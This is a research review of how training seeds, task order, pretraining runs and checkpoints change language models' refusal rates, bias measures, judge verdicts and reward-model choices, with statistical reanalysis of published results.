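Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two datasets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, from which safety-related questions had already been removed. They trained five copies of each model on each dataset, using a different seed for each copy. They gave every copy 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of refusal tests, and used a judge model to measure the share it fulfilled, which they call the harmfulness score.

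In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. These replies seem to have been generated at temperature 0.7, so the difference includes sampling randomness, but sampling is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if every request had the same chance of a harmful reply, sampling alone would typically spread five scores over less than 0.05, and unequal chances would narrow the spread further.

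Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every combination, at both temperatures, though the size of the increase varied across seeds. The effect of temperature was less consistent. When Fraser and colleagues compared temperatures, the Llama models were more harmful at 0.7 on average, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run might have concluded the opposite.

The training data mattered more than the seed. Fine-tuning did far less damage, again over five seeds, when Llama's own answers to the same questions replaced the human-written answers in each dataset. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, the models had much less refusal training to lose than a typical assistant.

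Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds. On average, the copies were safer than the original, though their scores varied widely. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after customers' fine-tuning. If so, the scores reflect those measures as well as the fine-tuning, and are weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself.

More recently, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and repeated three of their training recipes with a second seed. They measured unsafe answers on three sets of harmful requests, and over-refusal on 250 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question that uses "kill" in an innocent sense.

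The table shows the results after 12 passes through the data. Each gap between seeds is the standard deviation in the paper multiplied by √2, because the standard deviation of two values is their difference divided by √2.

| Training data | Mean over-refusal | Gap between seeds | Mean unsafe answers | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 70.0% | 3.2 points | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
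| Refusals, and Qwen's own answers to general requests | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 20.6% | 1.5 points |
| Refusals, answers from another dataset, and answers to harmless political requests | 9.0% | 0.4 points | 19.0% | 0.4 points |

López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that over-refusal measures were the least stable. Across all the training stages they compared, the largest gap was 0.080 for over-refusal and 0.023 for unsafe answers. However, the over-refusal test had 250 requests and the tests of harmful requests had 2,915 in total, so we would expect more noise in over-refusal anyway. The 0.080 gap is equivalent to 20 requests. It was the largest of 35 comparisons, and the models answered at temperature 0.6, so sampling may have produced much of it.

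The recipes, by contrast, differed in over-refusal by up to 67 points, an effect large enough to detect without many seeds. But two seeds give only one between-seed gap for each recipe at each stage, so López-Ávila and colleagues rightly describe their test as a sensitivity check that cannot give a robust estimate of variance.

### Seed and task order

Developers often fine-tune an assistant on several tasks in turn. The random seed determines the order of examples within each task, while the developer chooses the order of the tasks. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested the effects of both. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B assistants on writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. They ran all six possible task orders with one seed, then repeated one order with three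 seeds. A judge model counted harmful answers to 240 requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Range over six orders | Standard deviation over six orders | Standard deviation over three seeds, one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 57.9% to 76.2% | 7.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 19.6% to 52.1% | 12.2 points | 2.5 points |

For both models, the standard deviation across orders is about five times the one across seeds, even though every sequence used the same 15,000 examples. Harmful answers were most common when the science questions came last. When Llama was trained on the science questions first, that stage raised its rate of harmful answers only from 5.8% to 10.4%, but the sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. All six orders made both models more harmful, and the direction of change was also consistent in Fraser and colleagues' open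 models.

The estimate of the seed effect is unreliable because a standard deviation from three runs can easily be a few times too small, and the seed may matter more in other task orders. With a second seed, the final tasks ranked in the same order for Mistral, but sequences ending in code averaged 66.9%, compared with 62.5% for the first seed. That 4.4-point shift is large for a seed effect of 1.3 points. Task order probably matters more than the seed here, but the true ratio of their effects could be well below five.

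Task order affected the rate of harmful answers much less once Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 refusals and harmless answers into each task and penalised drift from the original model's outputs. The standard deviation across orders fell to 1.2 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Llama, though harmful answers had also become rare (7.4% and 1.1% on average), which left less room for variation. Mistral still refused between 56.0% and 67.8% of harmless requests, depending on the order.

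Repeating the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning can change refusals further. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gave models from separate pretraining runs the same safety training and found that they failed to refuse different prompts.

### Equal averages, different requests

Fraser and colleagues, López-Ávila and colleagues, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado all compare overall rates, which can stay the same while the answers to individual requests change. Let u be the share of requests that only the first model refuses and v the share that only the second refuses. Then

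difference in refusal rates = u − v,
disagreement rate = u + v.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the first line and add up in the second. Two models that each refuse 80 of 100 requests can still disagree on as many as 40 of them, just as two equally accurate classifiers can make conflicting predictions. In Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, where the two copies scored 0.73 and 0.82, they must disagree on at least 9% of requests and could disagree on as many as 45%.

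Larsen's data show that an overall refusal rate can hide many such changes. At temperature 1, running the same Llama model twice on the 876 requests would give different labels to about 106 of them. If changes toward and away from refusal were equally likely, the two refusal rates would typically differ by only about one percentage point.

The changes can also be concentrated in one kind of request. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the most common label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are approximate, but the contrast suggests that models' replies are least consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

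*Your fairness may vary* (2021) found a similar effect in toxicity classifiers. When DeBERTa-L was fine-tuned with different seeds, its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of how unequally its errors fell on different groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, the model could be one of the fairest in the study or one of the least fair.

Researchers would have to compare two fine-tuned assistants' replies request by request to find out how often they disagree on the same request. None of the three fine-tuning papers reports that figure. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have published the individual replies and labels, so others may be able to calculate it for their models.

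### Models that grade other models' answers

Studies of grading models usually repeat the sampling but not the training. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), an early example, kept the judge fixed and varied only the seed used to generate its verdicts.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) includes a small comparison of two copies of a Qwen-2.5-7B judge, trained to choose the better of two responses. Both were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and only the seed differed. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The average correlation between different models' errors was 0.24.

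These correlations can be turned into approximate disagreement rates. If two judges each have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong on a share e² + ρe(1 − e) of the pairs. Putting this into the earlier formula for two-answer questions gives

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ).

Hossain and colleagues don't report the two copies' accuracy alongside the correlations, but a group of six GRPO-trained judges, two of them based on Qwen, averaged 62%. If the copies were also that accurate, they would choose different responses in about 29% or 30% of pairs, while two different models would do so in about 36%. Two copies of the same judge would then disagree roughly four-fifths as often as two different judges of this quality. This estimate is rough and shouldn't be applied to stronger judges, because these ones do only somewhat better than guessing.

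Strong judges have been compared across different models but not across different seeds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for models that score responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, higher than for the two Qwen copies. By the same formula, two of these judges would disagree on only about 6% of pairs, because they make so few errors. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60, which implies about 16% disagreement. We can't tell how much of that 16% would remain between two copies of the same judge without training such models repeatedly.

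*Persuasion Index* (2026) used more seeds on a much smaller model, fine-tuning RoBERTa ten times to judge persuasiveness. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. One run identified no positive cases correctly, which inflates the spread, as the failed BERT runs did in the previous section.

### Moral judgments

No published study appears to have fine-tuned one language model with several seeds and compared the copies' moral judgments case by case. The closest results concern other kinds of judgment, such as the toxicity labels in the previous section and cognitive biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found that some cognitive biases nearly vanished with one seed and were strong with another.

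Existing work on moral judgments measures how consistent a fixed model is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 for verdicts on 2,939 everyday conflicts, and repeated the questions to measure how much the verdicts varied before any rewording. DeepSeek often gave different verdicts on the same conflict. Its average entropy was 0.157, where 0 means the same verdict every time and 1 means an even spread over all the options.

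A study of how the random seed used in fine-tuning affects moral judgments would therefore have to ask each fine-tuned copy about every case several times. With only one verdict per copy, researchers would mistake variation in a single model's answers to the same case for an effect of training.

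## Repeated pretraining and intermediate checkpoints

Repeatedly fine-tuning the same base model cannot reveal which of its mistakes and tendencies arose by chance during pretraining. To find those, researchers also have to repeat the pretraining with the same data and settings but a different random seed.

Few studies have repeated pretraining, because it takes a lot of computation. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters, 25 times. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) pretrained 50 BERT models of five sizes, which took about 3,840 hours on an eight-core TPU, or an average of 77 hours per run. Fine-tuning each model five times on three tasks took about 1,200 hours in all, or less than two hours per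 run. The largest of these models has only about 340 million parameters.

### What a pretraining seed controls

In both suites, the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times as part of their work on underspecification, and they describe the runs as differing only in their random seed.

The seed controls slightly more in the *PolyPythias* suite (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Its code shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes which pieces of text appear together in a sequence, as well as the initial weights and the order of the data.

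None of these suites varies the initial weights and the data separately, so none can show which matters more. Their effects may well differ in size, since Apicella and colleagues found that changing the initial weights often caused more disagreement than changing the data order in small networks for tables and images. Fixing the seed does not completely fix the outcome either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that reruns with the same initial weights and data order still diverged because of small differences in GPU arithmetic.

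### Gender bias in equally accurate BERT models

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned each of their five BERT-large models 20 times on each of several tasks. In one task, the model scores how similar two sentences are. To measure gender bias, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and recorded the gap between the two similarity scores. They did this for many occupations and correlated the gaps with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. A correlation of 0 means that the gaps have no linear relationship with those percentages.

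The 100 models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 for different types of pronoun-resolution models, so changing the seed could affect the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

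Part of this spread comes from fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues report F statistics of 9.7 for gender correlation in the similarity task and 7.9 in the pronoun task, and describe F as the ratio of the variance between pretraining runs to the variance within them. A reader could easily conclude that pretraining mattered eight or ten times as much as fine-tuning. But the p-values match the standard F statistic, which grows with the number of fine-tuning runs per pretraining run. With 20 of them, the share of the variance that comes from pretraining is approximately

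share = (F − 1) / (F + 19).

This gives about 30% for the similarity task and 26% for the pronoun task. For plain accuracy on the pronoun task, F was 49 and the share was about 71%, although accuracy varied very little. These shares are all rough because they are based on five pretraining runs.

Pretraining alone can also change how much a model stereotypes. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped completions of a text, the overall scores of the same five BERT models spanned 3.35 points. That range was wider than the range across the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data.

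Sellam and colleagues had five times as many pretraining runs, and trained five pronoun classifiers on each of their 25 BERT models. Accuracy was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the gender correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. When they averaged the correlation over the five classifiers for each BERT model, the averages had a spread of 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if pretraining had made no difference. If these spreads are standard deviations, pretraining accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance between individual classifiers, even allowing for rounding.

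That is far more than the 26% for the BERT-large models on a similar task. A likely reason is that Sellam and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen and trained only a small classifier on top, so chance had less effect in the later training. How much pretraining matters therefore depends on how much the later stages change the model.

A gender correlation can also vary because the test is too small. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between seeds on three gender-bias tests, and they suspect that short tests and poor questions explain more of the variation than real differences in bias do. Sellam and colleagues used a test with only 60 occupations. To check whether the differences were real, they trained 25 more classifiers on each of five BERT models and compared two of the models, whose gender correlations were 0.37 and 0.57 (p = 0.009). They seem to have picked this pair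 from ten possible pairs after noticing that one model stood out, so the p-value overstates the evidence somewhat.

### Testing a change to the training

Differences between runs can hide the effect of a deliberate change. Sellam and colleagues continued the pretraining of each BERT model on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns such as "he" and "she". This lowered the average gender correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. The untreated models differed from one another by up to 0.6, so comparing a treated model with an unrelated untreated one could easily have suggested that the treatment increased bias. Comparing each treated model with its own earlier version showed a clear effect (p = 0.001).

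Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, allows for chance in both the pretraining runs and the test items:

1. Draw a random set of pretraining runs, allowing repeats, from those available.
2. Draw a random set of test items in the same way.
3. Recalculate the effect using only those runs and items.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the effect has the wrong sign.

Ignoring the variation between runs or between occupations can make a result look too certain. The gender correlation differed by 0.064 between the treated models and 25 models pretrained from scratch on the swapped text. Resampling only the runs gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

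### How much pretraining adds to fine-tuning

To separate disagreement caused by pretraining from disagreement caused by fine-tuning, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models at each of five sizes, from the 4-layer BERT-mini to the 24-layer BERT-large, and fine-tuned each model five times per task. Their main task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

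For one test item, let c be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. As in the earlier formula for fine-tuned copies of different base models, the variance of c has two parts: V_F from fine-tuning, and V_P from differences between the pretraining runs' averages. Averaged over items, the chance that exactly one of two models is right is

same pretraining run: 2V_F,
different pretraining runs: 2(V_F + V_P).

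A new pretraining seed adds 2V_P, the difference between the two rates. Estimating V_P requires a correction, because an average of five fine-tuning runs is itself noisy. For BERT-large, V_F was 0.043, so this noise would add 0.043/5, or about 0.009, to the variance between the averages. After subtracting it, Zhong and colleagues estimated V_P at 0.007. Without this correction, the apparent effect of pretraining would be more than twice as large.

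The table gives their disagreement rates on MNLI. The rates match the formulas above, so they appear to leave out items where the two models gave different wrong answers.

| BERT size | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Share due to pretraining | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% | 0.2 points |
| Small | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% | 0.3 points |
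| Medium | 8.0% | 10.7% | 25% | 0.3 points |
| Base | 8.5% | 10.6% | 20% | 0.2 points |
| Large | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15% | 0.2 points |

Fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model already showed most of the disagreement. Across the tasks, fine-tuning contributed two to eight times as much variance as pretraining, and the ratio was higher for larger models. Accuracy barely differed between models, even though two models of the same size disagreed on about a tenth of the items.

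Sellam and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 25 BERT-base models. The table below shows their agreement rates as disagreement rates. HANS is a set of sentence pairs for testing models trained on MNLI, and the HANS row covers the pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence implies the other.

| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Share due to pretraining |
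|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.9% | 4.4% | 33% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 5.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| RTE (entailment, little data) | 25.7% | 27.0% | 5% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| HANS, misleading pairs | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |

Sellam and colleagues found that varying the pretraining seed adds 6.4 points of disagreement on HANS and 3.5 on MNLI, and they stress that the seed matters more on unfamiliar material. This holds in absolute terms, but disagreement between fine-tuning runs rises in the same proportion, so pretraining's share of the disagreement is 35% on both datasets. Zhong and colleagues, who used different training settings, found a share of 20% for BERT-base on MNLI, compared with 35% for the same model in Sellam and colleagues' work, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

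These shares seem hard to reconcile with the claim in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* that about 90% of the variance in generalisation came from the pretraining seed. The difference may arise because that paper compared overall performance, whereas the tables compare individual answers. Random changes from fine-tuning would mostly cancel out in overall accuracy, but pretraining that made a model rely more on shared words would change many HANS answers in the same direction. Pretraining could therefore cause a minority of the individual conflicts but most of the variation in accuracy. The HANS results fit this explanation, since accuracy on the misleading pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

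### Comparing models of different sizes

Zhong and colleagues used these rates to test whether larger models do better on every item. In a single comparison on MNLI, BERT-large was right and BERT-base wrong on 7% of items, and the reverse was true on 4.5%, so exactly one of the two was right on 11.5%. For two BERT-base models from different pretraining runs, the figure was 10.6%. Nearly all of the apparent effect of size was therefore within the noise floor, the difference expected between two runs of the same training procedure.

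To reduce the noise, Zhong and colleagues averaged each item's accuracy over all 50 models of a given size and compared the sizes. They also compared two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. These groups could differ only by chance, so comparing them showed how many items would seem to favour small models even if none really did. After subtracting this baseline, they estimated that BERT-large was worse than BERT-mini on at least 4% of MNLI items, despite being about 10 points more accurate overall. Some of those items had wrong or debatable labels, but most of the ones they checked by hand were labelled correctly.

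Two pretraining runs per size would have been enough to detect the effect, though the estimate would have been lower, at 1.9%. Repeated pretraining can therefore be useful even when researchers can do only a few runs.

### Decoder models

BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while today's assistants build on decoder models, which predict the next word from the text before it. Van der Wal and colleagues released a suite of decoders with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten runs, one from the original Pythia models and nine new ones, and each run used about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text.

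Accuracy was consistent between seeds except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, which were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. Two bad runs out of ten are too few to tell whether instability becomes more common as models grow. Like the failed fine-tuning runs, they fall outside the Rashomon set if they are clearly less accurate than the rest. But a prediction of what one more run would produce should still take them into account, because that run might fail the same way.

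The runs were much more similar in accuracy than in their individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the seed 0 run using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they disagreed on about 37%.

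This is several times the rate for most of the BERT classifiers, but the two are not directly comparable. The decoders answered without fine-tuning and made many more mistakes, which leaves more room for disagreement. On some harder tests, they did no better than guessing. A 37% disagreement rate between small base models is therefore a poor guide to how often two capable models would disagree on the same questions.

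Agreement (kappa) peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, when the models were just beginning to answer better than chance. It fell to about 0.5 by 10,000 steps and stayed there for the remaining 133,000 steps of training on the same data. One explanation is that early in training, models rely mostly on word frequencies, which every run learns alike. As they start to use context, they have more ways to differ.

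There is less evidence from larger decoders. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues used different seeds in 2024 to train ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture on 210 billion tokens each. Madaan's team analysed 21 intermediate checkpoints but did not release them, so other researchers cannot trace how the models' answers changed during training.

### Checkpoints from one run

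A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. One run can produce many of them with almost no extra compute (154 for each run in the Pythia suites), so they may seem like an easy substitute for repeated pretraining.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each run's earlier checkpoints with those of its final checkpoint. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose to about 0.5 by 1,000 steps, stayed level until about 10,000 steps, and then rose until the end of training. A checkpoint from 7% of the way through training matched its finished model about as well as two finished models from different seeds matched each other. Later checkpoints matched their finished model better than a finished model from another seed would.

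A simple model shows why. Let z be how strongly run r favours a given answer at step t, and write

z = m(t) + a + d(t).

Here m(t) is the average over all possible runs at that step, a is a lasting effect of the run's seed, and d(t) is a temporary fluctuation. Let A and D be the variances of a and d, and let ρ be the correlation between the fluctuations at two checkpoints. The expected squared differences are

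two runs at the same step: 2A + 2D,
two checkpoints of one run: [m(t) − m(t′)]² + 2D(1 − ρ).

The seed's lasting effect is the same at both checkpoints, so it cancels out of the second line. Only a few updates separate neighbouring checkpoints, so they also share most of their fluctuation, and ρ is close to 1. Suppose A is 3, D is 1 and ρ is 0.8, and the average run has stopped changing. The expected squared difference is then 8 between runs and 0.4 between checkpoints, so a noise floor estimated from checkpoints would be 20 times too small.

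Adding more checkpoints from the same run hardly improves an estimate of the average over seeds. With the same numbers, the correlation between two checkpoints of a run is (A + ρD)/(A + D), or 0.95. If n checkpoints all have correlation c with one another, they estimate the average as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent runs. Ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore equivalent to about 1.05 runs.

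The problem is worst near the end of training, when developers usually lower the learning rate and each update changes the weights less. Checkpoints that are far apart can have the opposite problem, since their answers may differ because the model has learned something in between, which is the m(t) term. In five of the runs that Sellam and colleagues trained, accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4% between one million and two million steps (p < 0.001). Counting this improvement as noise would make the noise floor too high.

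Checkpoints can still help show whether an answer had settled by the time training stopped. Small changes late in pretraining can affect the final model's behavior. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their last 1% of tokens refused differently after identical post-training.

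Apart from that work, the results in this section come from base models and task-specific classifiers. They don't show how much of a pretraining seed's effect carries over to a reward model built on the same base model. Measuring that requires training several separately pretrained models on the same preferences.

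## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different seeds

A reward model is a language model with an added layer, the reward head, that outputs a single number. Chance can affect its scores during both pretraining and fine-tuning on preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) built reward models on small Pythia decoders and varied only the seed that sets the head's initial weights and the order of the preference data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also varied the pretraining seed, so its experiment can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

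Two reward models are harder to compare than two classifiers, because the usual training method leaves part of every score undetermined.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and its free constant

Researchers typically train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

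Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 82%. If y⁺ is the response that the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Let C(x) be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Adding it to both scores changes nothing, because

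[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The preference data therefore cannot determine C(x), so its value for each prompt can differ between training runs. Suppose model A scores two responses 2.0 and 0.5, and model B scores them 12.0 and 10.5. Both predict that 82% of people would prefer the first response, although their raw scores are 10 points apart. On another prompt, B's scores might be 4 points below A's. Combining the models by taking the lower score would then use A on the first prompt and B on the second, regardless of the responses' quality.

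Eisenstein and colleagues removed this freedom by adding the penalty η( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )² to the loss, with η set to 0.01. The penalty pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero, which a model can achieve without changing the difference between them. In the example, A would subtract 1.25 from each score and B would subtract 11.25, leaving both with 0.75 and −0.75. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a system for collecting preference data, uses the same penalty for the same reason.

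Even with the penalty, scores for different prompts do not measure quality on a common scale, because a score of zero means roughly halfway between the two responses in a training pair, which may both have been good or both bad.

Another solution is to compare only what the constant cannot affect, such as the order of responses to one prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) converted scores to ranks within each prompt before comparing reward models, because the models' score ranges can differ widely.

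Raw scores can make reward models seem to disagree more than they do. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on one frozen copy of Gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter assistant. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14. But if one head scores a pair of responses 10 and 8 and another scores it 4 and 2, the variance for the preferred response is 18, even though the gap between the responses is 2 points for both heads. Adding a constant to all of a head's scores doesn't change its preferences, so unless training fixed that constant, it could account for some of the measured variance. The variance of the difference between the two responses' scores would be a safer measure.

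### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model with separate networks for processing input and generating output, five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They fine-tuned each of the 15 resulting models five times on each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models for every combination of task and size, or 225 in total.

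The pretraining seed set the initial weights and also determined which sample of the web corpus the model learned from, since no run completed a full pass through the corpus. In the BERT suites, by contrast, a new seed changed the initial weights and the order of the examples. Some of the apparent effect of the pretraining seed in the T5 models may therefore come from the data.

Two of the tasks used people's preferences. In TL;DR, people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, they compared an assistant's replies in a conversation. The third task, XSum/NLI, was to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. Its labels apply to single texts instead of pairs, so its scores have no arbitrary additive constant.

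The 25 models in each group had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data. The XL models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR and 69.2% on Helpfulness. Across the three sizes, the standard deviation was 0.3 to 0.8 points on these two tasks and 0.5 to 1.2 points on XSum/NLI.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe such models as agreeing on familiar data, but models can be similarly accurate without agreeing on individual pairs. Two models that are each 71.4% accurate would disagree on about 41% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. The paper does not report how often the models agreed on the held-out pairs, so it is unclear how much they already disagreed before anyone used them to select responses.

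### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires no further training. Eisenstein and colleagues checked how often two reward models would lead to the same response being kept. The table gives the results for the XL models on TL;DR and the agreement rate expected from random selection.

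| Responses to choose from | Same choice, same pretraining run | Same choice, different pretraining runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 61.8% | 25% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |

When choosing from 16 summaries, two equally accurate reward models from different pretraining runs chose different ones 60% of the time. On Helpfulness, two XL models chose the same reply out of 16 in 54.7% of cases when they came from the same pretraining run and in 43.6% when they came from different runs. The cross-run averages cover 250 pairs of models, but the pairs are far from independent because they come from only five pretraining runs.

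The models could produce these figures even if their standards were similar. Among 64 summaries, several may be almost equally good, and a tiny difference in scores then decides which one comes first. A better test of whether the models' standards differ is how highly one model scores the summary that another chose.

For the XL reward models on TL;DR, a random summary scored 0.673 on average. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.881 according to the model that chose it, a gain of 2.208. Other models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summary 2.631, which is 89% of that gain, and models from different pretraining runs scored it 2.349, which is 76%. Measuring gains relative to a random summary cancels any constant offset left in the scores. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary only about a quarter of the time, but each scored the other's choice far above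 average.

The 76% figure is almost the same for every n from 2 to 64. This is what we would expect if the two models' scores for responses to the same prompt had a fixed correlation. If model 2's scores have the same spread as model 1's and rise in a straight line with them, then

average gain on model 2 = ρ × average gain on model 1,

where ρ is the correlation. The ratio gives a ρ of about 0.76 across pretraining runs and 0.89 within one. If the scores also follow a normal distribution, two models should agree on which of two responses is better with probability

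1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This formula predicts agreement of 77% across runs and 85% within a run, close to the observed 78.1% and 85.9%. With a fixed correlation below 1, two models choose the same candidate less often as candidates are added, so the falling agreement in the table doesn't require the models to diverge on high-scoring summaries.

### Disagreement as the policy is trained

Developers also use reward models to train the policy itself, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty with weight λ limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, and a lower λ allows it to change more.

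Eisenstein and colleagues examined how this affects agreement on TL;DR. Every 2,000 training steps, they took five of the policy's summaries for each validation prompt and measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked them, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

The average correlation fell during training, most of all when λ was low. It was substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs than for those from the same run. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the preference data underspecify the reward model on the kinds of text the trained policy produces.

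There is another possible reason for the fall. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a part common to both models, with variance V across the five summaries, and a separate part of its own, with variance N. The correlation between the two models' scores is then

V / (V + N).

If RLHF makes the summaries more alike in quality, V shrinks. A drop in V from 3 to 1, with N fixed at 1, would lower the correlation from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the models' own contributions would vary no more than before. Reporting V and N separately would distinguish this from real divergence between the models, which a rank correlation alone cannot do.

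### Later studies on decoder models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison of pretraining seeds using reward models built on current decoders. The base models needed to do so exist at small sizes. PolyPythias includes models with up to 410 million parameters, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes that the DataDecide suite includes repeated runs with 1 billion parameters.

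The closest later evidence covers only fine-tuning seeds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports five reward models with different seeds, all based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and five more that all used seed 42. The models in the second group differ from each other only because of effects such as rounding on graphics chips. The paper evaluates both groups on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

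| Area | Standard deviation, different seeds | Standard deviation, same seed |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Mathematics | 3.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Following precise instructions | 3.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Safety | 3.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Ties | 7.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Average of the six | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |

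The average score varied less than the score in any single area, because gains in some areas offset losses in others. For example, the models trained with seed 42 averaged only 0.6 points below the five-seed group, but scored 9.3 points higher on safety and 5.1 points lower on focus. A developer who chose between two such reward models by overall score could get a noticeably different standard of safety without knowing it.

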